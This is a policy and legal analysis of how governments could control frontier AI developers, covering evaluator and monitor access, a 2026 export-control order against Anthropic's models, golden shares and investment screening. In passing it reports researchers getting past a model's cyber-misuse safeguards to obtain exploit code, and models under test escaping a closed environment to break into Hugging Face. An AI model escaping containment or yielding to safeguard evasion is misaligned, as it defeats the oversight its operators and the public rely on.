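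The evaluators study how models behave and how well the companies control them, and they serve the public. A government monitor for a screening condition would study who has access to what and report to officials. A state would have to change several terms of the evaluators' arrangement to adapt it for this purpose. The company now lets the evaluators in voluntarily and could presumably end their access, whereas a monitor needs a right of access that lasts as long as the condition does. The company could redact what the public reads but nothing that goes to the government. The monitor would have to report a suspected breach at once, without clearing it with the company first. Someone other than the company would have to approve the monitor's appointment and dismissal, even if the company pays the monitor.

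Screening conditions are tied to the risk from a deal. A monitor imposed because of a Gulf investor could therefore check that investor's access to research, but could not ordinarily examine the developer's own release decisions. A golden share or a contract could give the monitor a wider task if the developer agreed.

Companies can fairly object that every person with broad access is another way for secrets to leak, and that a foreign intelligence service would take an interest in the monitors as soon as it knew their names. Bank examiners see confidential accounts but can't take the bank's assets, whereas a monitor with access to a model's weights might be able to copy them. The risk is smaller if monitors can read the logs and question the staff but can't access the weights. METR's kind of work requires more access, because testing a model means using it, but the tester can do so through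 the company's servers without holding a copy.

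## US orders to AI developers and offers of public equity in 2026

In 2026 the US government kept Anthropic's best models off the market for 18 days, and OpenAI delayed a launch at the government's request. The government had no golden share in a frontier AI developer at the time, and no foreign takeover of one to review. Politicians and at least one developer also proposed that year that the public should own shares in these companies.

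The government's interventions differed in legal force.

| Date in 2026 | Addressee | Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic | Licence needed before any foreign national could use two models | Binding order, with criminal and civil penalties |
| Late June | OpenAI | Limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners | Request |
| 29 September | Six companies | Accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight | Voluntary commitment |
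| Reported in early December | OpenAI and Anthropic | Pause research on breaking encryption | Request |

### The June order to Anthropic

Anthropic offered its strongest model at the time in two versions. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, available only to a limited group of customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and write code that showed how to exploit them.

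On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, reprinted in News Times (2026). The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic could not identify its foreign users in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers the order did not cover.

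Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), writing that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated in an open letter, but a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release had led to the controls. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders can't settle the argument.

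### Is access to a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, can tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. The bureau doesn't have to publish a rule or consult anyone first. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two provisions:

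- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The second provision applies to named countries, but the letter required a licence for every foreign national, whatever their country or occupation. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a requirement covering all foreign nationals.

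The larger doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users receive only answers, not the weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, pending in Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacked that power in June.

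The government could respond that enough access to a model amounts to a transfer of its technology, because a user can send the model huge numbers of questions and train another model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the regulations don't treat giving a foreign national in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

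Model weights are different because anyone who holds them has the technology itself, and the Harvard essay accepts that access to them is probably a release. Export controls would therefore give Washington a much better legal basis for stopping a foreign company from licensing the weights, a deal that CFIUS can't review. But BIS has no entry for weights on its control lists. In May 2025, the Trump administration rescinded the Biden administration's rule that created one, so officials would need a new rule or another letter.

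Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, and no court ruled on the order. The procedure gave Anthropic less protection than a CFIUS review, in which the parties may see and respond to the unclassified evidence. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

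### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, with users at first limited to half their normal weekly allowance, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

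In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and agreed to give officials access to future frontier models before release.

Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and that Anthropic has no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm acted for a customer harmed by the order, but its description of these gaps matches the wording it quotes.

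As at US Steel, the government used a one-off power to obtain lasting commitments, but Anthropic's are much weaker legally. Their full terms are not public, and the only sanction for breaking them is a licence requirement that a court might strike down. That threat is still serious for a company that depends on its newest model for revenue, because 18 days is far less than a court would normally need to reach a final judgment.

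### GPT-5.6: a request with an order in the background

While Lutnick's order to Anthropic was still in force, the White House offices for cyber security and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time Washington had asked an American developer to restrict a model in advance. According to its source, the offices made the request because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos.

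OpenAI opened a preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol to around 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participants, and that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected such severe limits. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said more mildly that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

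The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, then examined the model further while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

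On paper, Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before release. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to a drug regulator's, but the final text rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, as Tech Policy Press reported. OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any rule.

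Spencer Fane argues that the order to Anthropic made the voluntary framework coercive in practice. The argument has considerable merit, since OpenAI had just watched a rival lose its flagship product in an afternoon. But OpenAI had been showing the government its model for about a month, starting before the order, so fear of a similar letter can't explain all of its cooperation. OpenAI was also able to release the model publicly within two weeks and has announced no commitments like Anthropic's in return. The government's request for a delay worked partly because both sides expected it to be short. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have agreed to wait six months.

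### The White House accord and its deadlines

The government then tried to settle the rules for all the leading developers at once. It did not publish the framework that the June executive order called for, and on 9 September a group of advocates urged Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Amazon and Microsoft, which sell access to frontier models through their clouds, did not sign.

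The accord consists of internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reported that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

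The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The wording is softer for compliance reviews by an independent committee of each board, which the companies "will aim" to have by the same date (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

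The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. This concern is about how the models behave, regardless of who owns the company, so a screening law is poorly suited to addressing it. Without the accord, only a golden share or a statute could do so.

But a company can leave the accord without penalty. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Each company also hires its own auditor, whereas under a strict CFIUS agreement the government must approve the outside monitor. OpenAI and Anthropic had let outside evaluators in before the December meeting, so the accord may change more at the other four companies.

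A public promise can still have some legal force. US consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so the Federal Trade Commission could bring a case against a developer that advertised an independent audit and never held one. The case would punish the false statement but would not require anyone to keep auditing.

### The cryptography request

In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had used AI to find weaknesses in the methods that protect digital communications and had told the government about them. On 3 December the White House repeated its assessment that the discoveries "do not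 present an immediate and widespread threat".

The companies replied publicly two days later in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

They may have slowed some work without announcing it, and the agency's exact wording is not public. But the published response falls short of the reported request, and no penalty has been reported. An export-control letter could have kept the findings from foreign nationals, but it probably could not have stopped American employees from doing research in an American office, so it was not an obvious substitute.

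### A 5 percent stake, a 50 percent stake

Public ownership would give the government a different kind of influence. Sam Altman has reportedly suggested giving public funds 5 percent of each leading AI company, and Bernie Sanders's bill would require a 50 percent public stake with voting rights. President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes, which would fit the government's investments in Intel and the miner MP Materials.

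A 5 percent stake would bring mainly income. In a company worth $1 trillion, it would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each American. The public would see that money only if the company paid dividends or the fund sold its shares, and developers that spend everything they earn on computing power may pay no dividends for years. Any votes attached to the stake would give even less influence at OpenAI than at other companies, because its 2025 restructuring gave its nonprofit foundation the right to appoint the directors.

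Sanders's proposed 50 percent stake would carry voting rights, so the state could block any shareholder resolution that needs a majority, such as a merger or a change to the charter. It could usually pass resolutions too, since some other shareholders would not vote. It could not veto a model release, because boards and managers decide on releases without asking shareholders. To stop one, the state would have to elect directors who shared its view, and a special arrangement for appointing directors, like OpenAI's, could prevent that unless the law overrode it.

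The state's 50 percent stake would also shrink to 45 percent if the company later sold new shares equal to a tenth of its enlarged capital and the state bought none of them. A golden share would keep its vetoes through any number of funding rounds.

Trump has shown interest in public equity but has not set out terms, so it is impossible to say whether he would want voting rights. The government's passive stake in Intel suggests that he might accept a similar arrangement, while its veto rights at US Steel suggest that he likes vetoes. Anthropic has not taken part in the talks about public equity. David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom Trump made his adviser on AI, has warned against nationalising the industry. His warning applies much more to the Sanders bill, which would make the state the largest owner of each company, than to a 5 percent holding without special rights.

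Neither proposal has made much progress. The September accord, the main agreement between Trump and the developers, covers controls and audits but transfers no shares. The Sanders bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

### When the regulator owns shares

Public ownership would create a conflict of interest, because the government would profit from companies that it also has to restrain. Suppose that Anthropic had been worth $1 trillion in June, that a public fund had owned 5 percent of it, and that the suspension of Fable 5 had cut its value by a tenth. Lutnick's letter would then have cost the public $5 billion on paper. An official facing a loss of that size might wait for better evidence before issuing a safety order, and might wait too long.

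If the government had owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, many people would have assumed that it shut down Fable 5 to help its own investment, even if the security concern was genuine. There is no evidence that Anthropic's absence from the equity talks influenced its treatment in June, but a government with shares in Anthropic's rivals would find it hard to prove that it had acted impartially. Equal stakes in every leading developer would remove this suspicion, but they would give the state a reason to protect those companies against newcomers, including developers that publish their weights for free.

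Supporters reply that ownership gives the public a share of the profits and a voice in a technology that will affect everybody. They can add that the federal government already has a conflict of interest, since it takes 21 percent of a company's taxable profits. That is a fair point, but the same rate applies to every company, and officials don't see a decision's effect on tax revenue the next morning, as they would with a share price.

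Supporters of public equity as a way to give the public a voice seldom address the fact that only voting shares would do so, and that voting shares would give the regulator a say in running the company it regulates. Whoever controlled the fund would cast those votes, most likely people the president had appointed. Congress could put the shares in an independent fund and forbid its managers to discuss regulation with the agencies. That would help with the financial conflict, but an independent fund would probably not be much of an obstacle to a president who can force Nvidia's board to restore its chief executive.

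Italy has had a similar overlap at Telecom Italia, where the government can use the golden power against investors who compete with its own postal company for influence.

A golden share without economic value, like the one in US Steel, avoids the financial side of the problem because the government loses nothing on the share when it uses its veto. The government can still use the veto for political reasons.

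## Golden share or screening, tested on eight decisions of a frontier AI developer

Larkfield is a fictional frontier AI developer. A charitable foundation owns 52 percent of its shares and chooses most of its directors. Domestic investors, including the founders and staff, own 38.1 percent. A state-owned fund from outside the EU owns the remaining 9.9 percent and has ordinary votes, but no board seat, board observer or access to technical information. Larkfield has hundreds of millions of users, trains its models in its home country, sells a tool for finding security flaws in software and has no defence contracts.

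The test treats Larkfield in turn as a British company under the National Security and Investment Act, an Italian company under the golden power and an American company under CFIUS. The golden share copies the reserved powers in US Steel's charter, with laboratories and data centres in place of steelworks. The company that wants to license Larkfield's weights and the rival that wants its staff are both foreign and from outside the EU, because that is where the screening laws are most likely to apply.

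| Decision | US Steel-style golden share | UK Act | Italy's golden power | CFIUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a foreign buyer | Reaches a merger, not a share purchase | Only with a trigger event | Only with a trigger event | Only with a trigger event |
| Takeover by a domestic buyer | Reaches a merger, not a share purchase | Only with a trigger event | Does not reach it | Does not reach it |
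| The fund's 9.9 percent stake | Does not reach it | Does not reach it | Does not reach it | Does not reach it |
| Licence of the model weights | Does not reach it | Only with a trigger event | Only with a trigger event | Does not reach it |
| Rival licenses the technology and hires the staff | Does not reach it | Only with a trigger event (the licence) | Only with a trigger event (the licence) | Only if the deal amounts to buying a business |
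| Moving headquarters or training abroad | Reaches headquarters; training doubtful | Does not reach it | Only with a trigger event (headquarters) | Does not reach it |
| Changing the chief executive or charter | Does not reach it | Does not reach it | Only with a trigger event (such as a shareholder pact) | Does not reach it |
| Releasing or withholding a model | Does not reach it | Does not reach it | Does not reach it | Does not reach it |

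### The surprising cells

**Takeovers.** The Deep Dive reports that US Steel's charter also lets the president block mergers and consolidations. A merger needs Larkfield's agreement, so its charter can forbid one. But if the foundation sells its 52 percent, Larkfield itself takes no action that would need consent. The US government had little reason to close this gap at US Steel, because a single owner holds all the ordinary shares and any foreign buyer would face CFIUS review. A British minister could review a sale to a domestic buyer, but an Italian minister could not, because the golden power mostly excludes purely domestic deals in AI.

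**The small stake.** The fund's 9.9 percent is just below Italy's 10 percent threshold and within the American exemption for small passive holdings. But a small shareholder can also gain influence through a contract. In November 2026 the chip company Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that Broadcom already supplied Anthropic with computing equipment and had offered financing to help it pay the rent. It adds that there is no evidence of a supplier using such contractual rights to press the company. If Larkfield's fund also leased it data centres, a British minister could argue that the stake and the leases together gave the fund material influence, whereas CFIUS would look for specific rights over technology, data or board seats.

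**The licence.** The Act treats a right to use the weights as control of an asset, but CFIUS has no power over a licence alone, so an American government would have to use export controls. A golden share like the one in US Steel would not help, because none of its reported veto rights concerns technology.

**Moving abroad.** US Steel needs consent to move production or jobs out of the United States. Larkfield could train its next model in a foreign data centre without closing a laboratory or dismissing anyone, and then argue that it had moved nothing. The British cell has an exception because, if Larkfield licensed its weights to its own foreign subsidiary for that training, the licence could be a trigger event even though both companies have the same owner.

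**The chief executive.** Italy decided who could name Pirelli's chief executive, but only because two shareholders had to renew a pact. Larkfield's foundation holds a majority alone and needs no pact, so an Italian minister would probably never get that opportunity.

**Model releases.** None of the four instruments lets a state delay a release. Washington delayed one in June 2026 with an export-control letter and a request. A veto limited to releases would also not cover incidents that occur before anyone decides to release a model. In one such incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July 2026, models under test escaped from a closed environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI.

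The golden share did poorly mostly because its list was written for a steelmaker. A list written for Larkfield could include licences, the place of training, charter changes and releases, though it couldn't forbid engineers to resign. A government can't adapt a screening law to one company in this way.

### Case one: the fund goes from 9.9 to 26 percent

Suppose the fund buys more shares in four steps, always from domestic investors, so the foundation keeps its 52 percent. During these purchases, the fund obtains a board observer and regular technical briefings.

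| Step | UK Act | Italy's golden power | CFIUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 12.9 percent, no new rights | Nothing to review | Must notify (passes 10 percent) | No review, but the fund loses the exemption for small holdings |
| To 16.9 percent, with an observer and briefings | Call-in possible if this is material influence | Must notify (passes 15 percent) | Can review, because of the observer |
| To 24.9 percent, no new rights | No new trigger event if the fund already has material influence | Must notify (passes 20 percent) | Little new to review unless the fund gains control |
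| To 26 percent | Needs approval in advance | Must notify (passes 25 percent) | Must file 30 days before closing |

The table omits the golden share because it doesn't apply at any step, though the government's director would at least hear of the purchases.

Italian officials review the fund's investment four times and can set conditions each time, while British officials may not hear of it until the last step, when the fund's observer could have been attending board meetings for years. The step to 16.9 percent matters most because the fund then starts to learn how Larkfield trains its models. A British minister who heard of that step in time could call it in for review, end the technical briefings and require approval for any later purchase. In the United States, CFIUS has jurisdiction once the fund has an observer, because Larkfield holds so much personal data. But the fund might not have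 to file until its stake reaches 26 percent, when filing becomes mandatory because a foreign state owns the fund.

The last step also lets the fund block changes to a British company's articles of association, which take 75 percent of the votes cast. With 26 percent, the fund can stop an amendment even if every other shareholder supports it. Inserting a golden share requires such an amendment, so a British government that hopes to agree one with Larkfield needs to do so before the fund passes 25 percent, or else make the fund's support a condition of clearance.

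If the fund bought non-voting shares, a 26 percent stake would still need British approval, because the British threshold counts shares as well as votes. The American filing rule counts only votes, so the fund would not have to file on that ground. Amazon's and Google's Anthropic stakes are non-voting and make up 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company after its stock market listing, according to Zinner.

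### Case two: a rival takes the technology and the team

In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license the model-building software of Poolside, an AI developer, and to hire 109 of its staff. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* that a letter about the deal stated it was not an acquisition. Poolside builds programming models, particularly for government and defence software, and has offices in the United States and Paris. 杨 reports in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工*, a Chinese article relaying Bloomberg, that Nvidia also invested $1 billion in Poolside at a valuation of $12 billion, that existing shareholders received a payout, and that Poolside stayed independent.

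That investment would buy about 8 percent of Poolside, a stake below every percentage threshold in the British and American rules. In Italy, the stake would be below the thresholds for AI companies but above the lowest ones for defence companies. The licence fee is half the company's valuation and equals about $55 million for each person Nvidia hired.

An earlier case makes it easier to follow how regulators treat such deals. On 24 December 2025 Nvidia announced a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other executives. Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two Democratic senators, put the price at $20 billion and wrote that the deal appeared designed to escape antitrust review. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion.

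The response came in stages:

- In January 2026 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said that the agency would investigate deals of this type, according to Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026).
- The Justice Department opened an inquiry soon after the announcement and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The public learned of this only in September, from the New York Times.
- Investigators could seek fines, but The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* considers it unlikely that they would force Nvidia to unwind the deal.

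Groq meanwhile had to raise $650 million to rebuild around the people who remained. Nvidia replies that the deal rewarded entrepreneurs and benefits consumers. It can add that Groq still exists, that others may license the same technology, and that engineers are free to change jobs. Those points are all true, and together they explain why merger law fits such deals badly. It generally applies to a change of control, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. Britain's competition regulator went further in 2024, when it treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the team at the AI developer Inflection, along with a licence, as a merger, which it then cleared.

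Now suppose that an American company offers Larkfield the Poolside terms.

1. *Golden share.* The reported US Steel list gives the state no veto. The staff resign on their own account, and the company only signs a licence.
2. *UK Act.* The licence gives the rival a right to use an asset, so the minister can call it in. Nobody has to notify it. If officials read about it on the day, an interim order can stop the transfer of code and weights while they assess the deal. A final order can limit what the rival may use, and where, but it can't make 109 people stay.
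3. *Golden power.* Larkfield must notify a resolution that gives a company outside the EU the use of strategic technology. The government can veto it, as it vetoed Manta's joint venture in China.
4. *CFIUS.* An American rival is outside its powers. With a foreign rival, the committee would have to decide whether the licence, the staff and anything else that moved added up to a business.

The licence is the part a state can control. Without it, Larkfield could sue its former researchers and their new employer for using its trade secrets, and a cautious rival will pay a great deal to remove that risk. A government can make the hiring much less useful by refusing the licence, although the researchers would still remember which methods failed. A rival prepared to take the legal risk could hire the same people one at a time, and none of the four instruments would apply.

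### Where a state's veto would sit beside the labs' own controls

Larkfield's foundation resembles the bodies that already have special rights at OpenAI and Anthropic. A government that adds a golden share to such a company has to design the share to work alongside those rights.

OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Only the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint its directors, and it can remove them, according to Delaware News (2025). According to the California Attorney General (2025), this control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and lasts as long as the Foundation holds them. The Foundation's safety and security committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice.

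That committee already has roughly the power over releases that a state might want. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that has campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring and so isn't neutral, doubts that the committee can use this power well. The coalition found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. It is also on the public record that in September 2026 every Foundation director except Kolter sat on the company's board. The coalition asks OpenAI to confirm that these rights would survive a stock market listing, which the company is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

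State officials obtained these terms without a share or a screening law. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and they used this to secure 20 concessions. One commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' duties and its mission. This resembles US Steel's promise to stay in Pittsburgh but has a wider escape clause.

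Two groups elect Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as independent and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four. The seven co-founders elect the other three through a single share with 50.1 percent of the general vote. Trust-appointed directors became a majority only in 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so the trust can't halt a release itself.

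Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust's share and the founders' share, neither of which has any economic rights. A state's golden share would have the same legal form. Anthropic is a Delaware company, so amending its charter normally requires a board resolution and then a majority of the votes. To create the golden share, the government would therefore have to persuade a board that the trust mostly chose, and then the founders. Public shareholders could not block the amendment.

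If the state had a veto over releases at OpenAI, a model could be released only if the company approved it, the committee did not object and the government consented. Any of the three could stop a release but none could compel one, so the veto would not help a government get access to a model the committee had withheld.

A veto over changes to the existing controls would be a more modest right and might be more useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. At OpenAI, the existing controls depend on the Foundation keeping its Class N shares. If either company needed the state's consent to weaken the trust or the Foundation, the state would protect these bodies without taking part in ordinary decisions, though it would also be protecting people it did not choose and might come to dislike.

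Formal rights don't always settle the outcome. OpenAI's board had the undoubted power to dismiss Sam Altman and did so on 17 November 2023, but he was back four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him then left. A minister who vetoed the choice of a popular chief executive could face similar resistance, since staff could block the decision by threatening to move to a rival together.

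### The best case for screening

Screening takes less work for the state. Officials work on a company only when one of its deals comes up for review, and they clear most deals within weeks. A government with a golden share needs people all year round who understand Larkfield well enough to answer its technical and urgent requests.

Courts can check how a government uses a screening law. The Lazio court struck out part of the UniCredit decree, and the judges in the Jupiter case insisted on due process even while appointing a receiver. The US Steel charter, by contrast, doesn't require the president to give a reason for refusing consent.

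A screening law also does not need the company's agreement. Anthropic has refused even to discuss giving the government equity, according to scenarica, and has proposed a tax on the AI sector instead. Unless a legislature imposes it, a golden share requires consent, which the companies most determined to keep the state out will not give. A screening law applies equally to Larkfield and its rivals, so no developer is penalised for having once needed a favour from the government.

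### The best case for a golden share

Anthropic's structure is the strongest argument for a golden share. Someone who bought every ordinary share, including the founders' own, would have only 49.9 percent of the general vote and could not elect any directors as long as the founders voted their special share together. The founders and trustees can keep control without selling anything, so a law that covers acquisitions gives a government almost no hold over the company. A golden share works without a sale and also binds domestic owners. CFIUS does not bind them, and neither does most of the golden power in the case of AI.

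The golden share's closed list is a weakness because it may omit actions that prove dangerous in 2028 but that nobody has foreseen, though it also tells the company exactly what it must ask the state about.

Investors may be less easily deterred than critics expect. Anthropic warned in its filing that buyers of ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", yet the company and its selling shareholders raised about $107 billion in the November listing and the private sale alongside it, before the underwriters took extra shares. The comparison with a golden share is limited, because founders who own billions of dollars of the stock want it to rise, and trustees have at least a duty to the company's purpose. A minister may refuse consent for unrelated reasons, such as an election in a region where Larkfield planned to close an office. A golden share that limits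 the permitted reasons for refusal should therefore deter fewer investors than one like US Steel's.

### Drafting a combined arrangement

A government can leave share purchases to its screening law and use a golden share to control the company's own decisions. In an EU country, the golden share would also have to pass the EU treaty test that Italy's old golden share powers failed. The steps below take this into account.

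1. **List the acts, and the dangers that justify a refusal.** For Larkfield, the list would cover:
   - transferring or licensing the weights of any model above a stated level of training computation, including to its own subsidiaries, or storing them at a new location
   - licensing its training methods, or giving up legal claims, in favour of a company that has hired more than 20 of its researchers within a year
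   - training such a model abroad or moving the legal seat
   - merging, or selling the subsidiary that holds the weights
   - weakening the foundation's rights or the golden share itself
   - publishing the weights of such a model

A government that also wants a say over models Larkfield releases through its own servers should ask for a short delay instead of a permanent veto, because the company can withdraw those models later. Each item should name a danger, such as access by a hostile state, so that a court can test a refusal against that danger.

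2. **Name an office as the holder.** The minister responsible for investment screening is the natural choice, because the same officials will then see both the fund's purchases and Larkfield's requests. The holder should be able to delegate in writing, but never to anyone with an interest in a rival laboratory. If two departments share the right, the charter needs a rule for deadlock. Anthropic's founders have one: if most of them can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's.

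3. **Add information rights.** Anthropic's trustees had a right to advance notice of certain major actions from the start, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Larkfield should give the state similar notice, and also report any investor who gains an observer, a technical briefing or a large supply contract, whatever the size of the stake. That would alert a British minister to the fund at 16.9 percent. It should report departures of senior researchers and serious incidents in testing too, since the Hugging Face break-in involved no decision that a veto could have stopped.

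4. **Set a deadline for each decision.** Ten working days would suit a release and 30 a licence, with one extension if the minister gives written reasons. If the minister doesn't answer, the company may go ahead, as under the Italian law. This puts the risk of delay on the state, which is the right place for it: Fable 5 was off the market for 18 days in June 2026, and a developer can't plan around a consent that may never come. The clock should start only when the request is complete, and Larkfield should not be able to split one licence into ten small ones to exhaust the officials.

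5. **Add an expiry condition.** The share could lapse when Larkfield has trained no model above the stated level for three years, or when a statute gives the state the same powers over all developers. The parties should revise the computing level every two years. An expiry test should depend on facts that outsiders can check. The Anthropic founders' share ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the company that holds it for 90 days. Conditions on the fund belong in the screening order and need their own exit. They could end, as at Pirelli, when its stake falls below a stated percentage, with a limit on the number of shares as well to guard against dilution.
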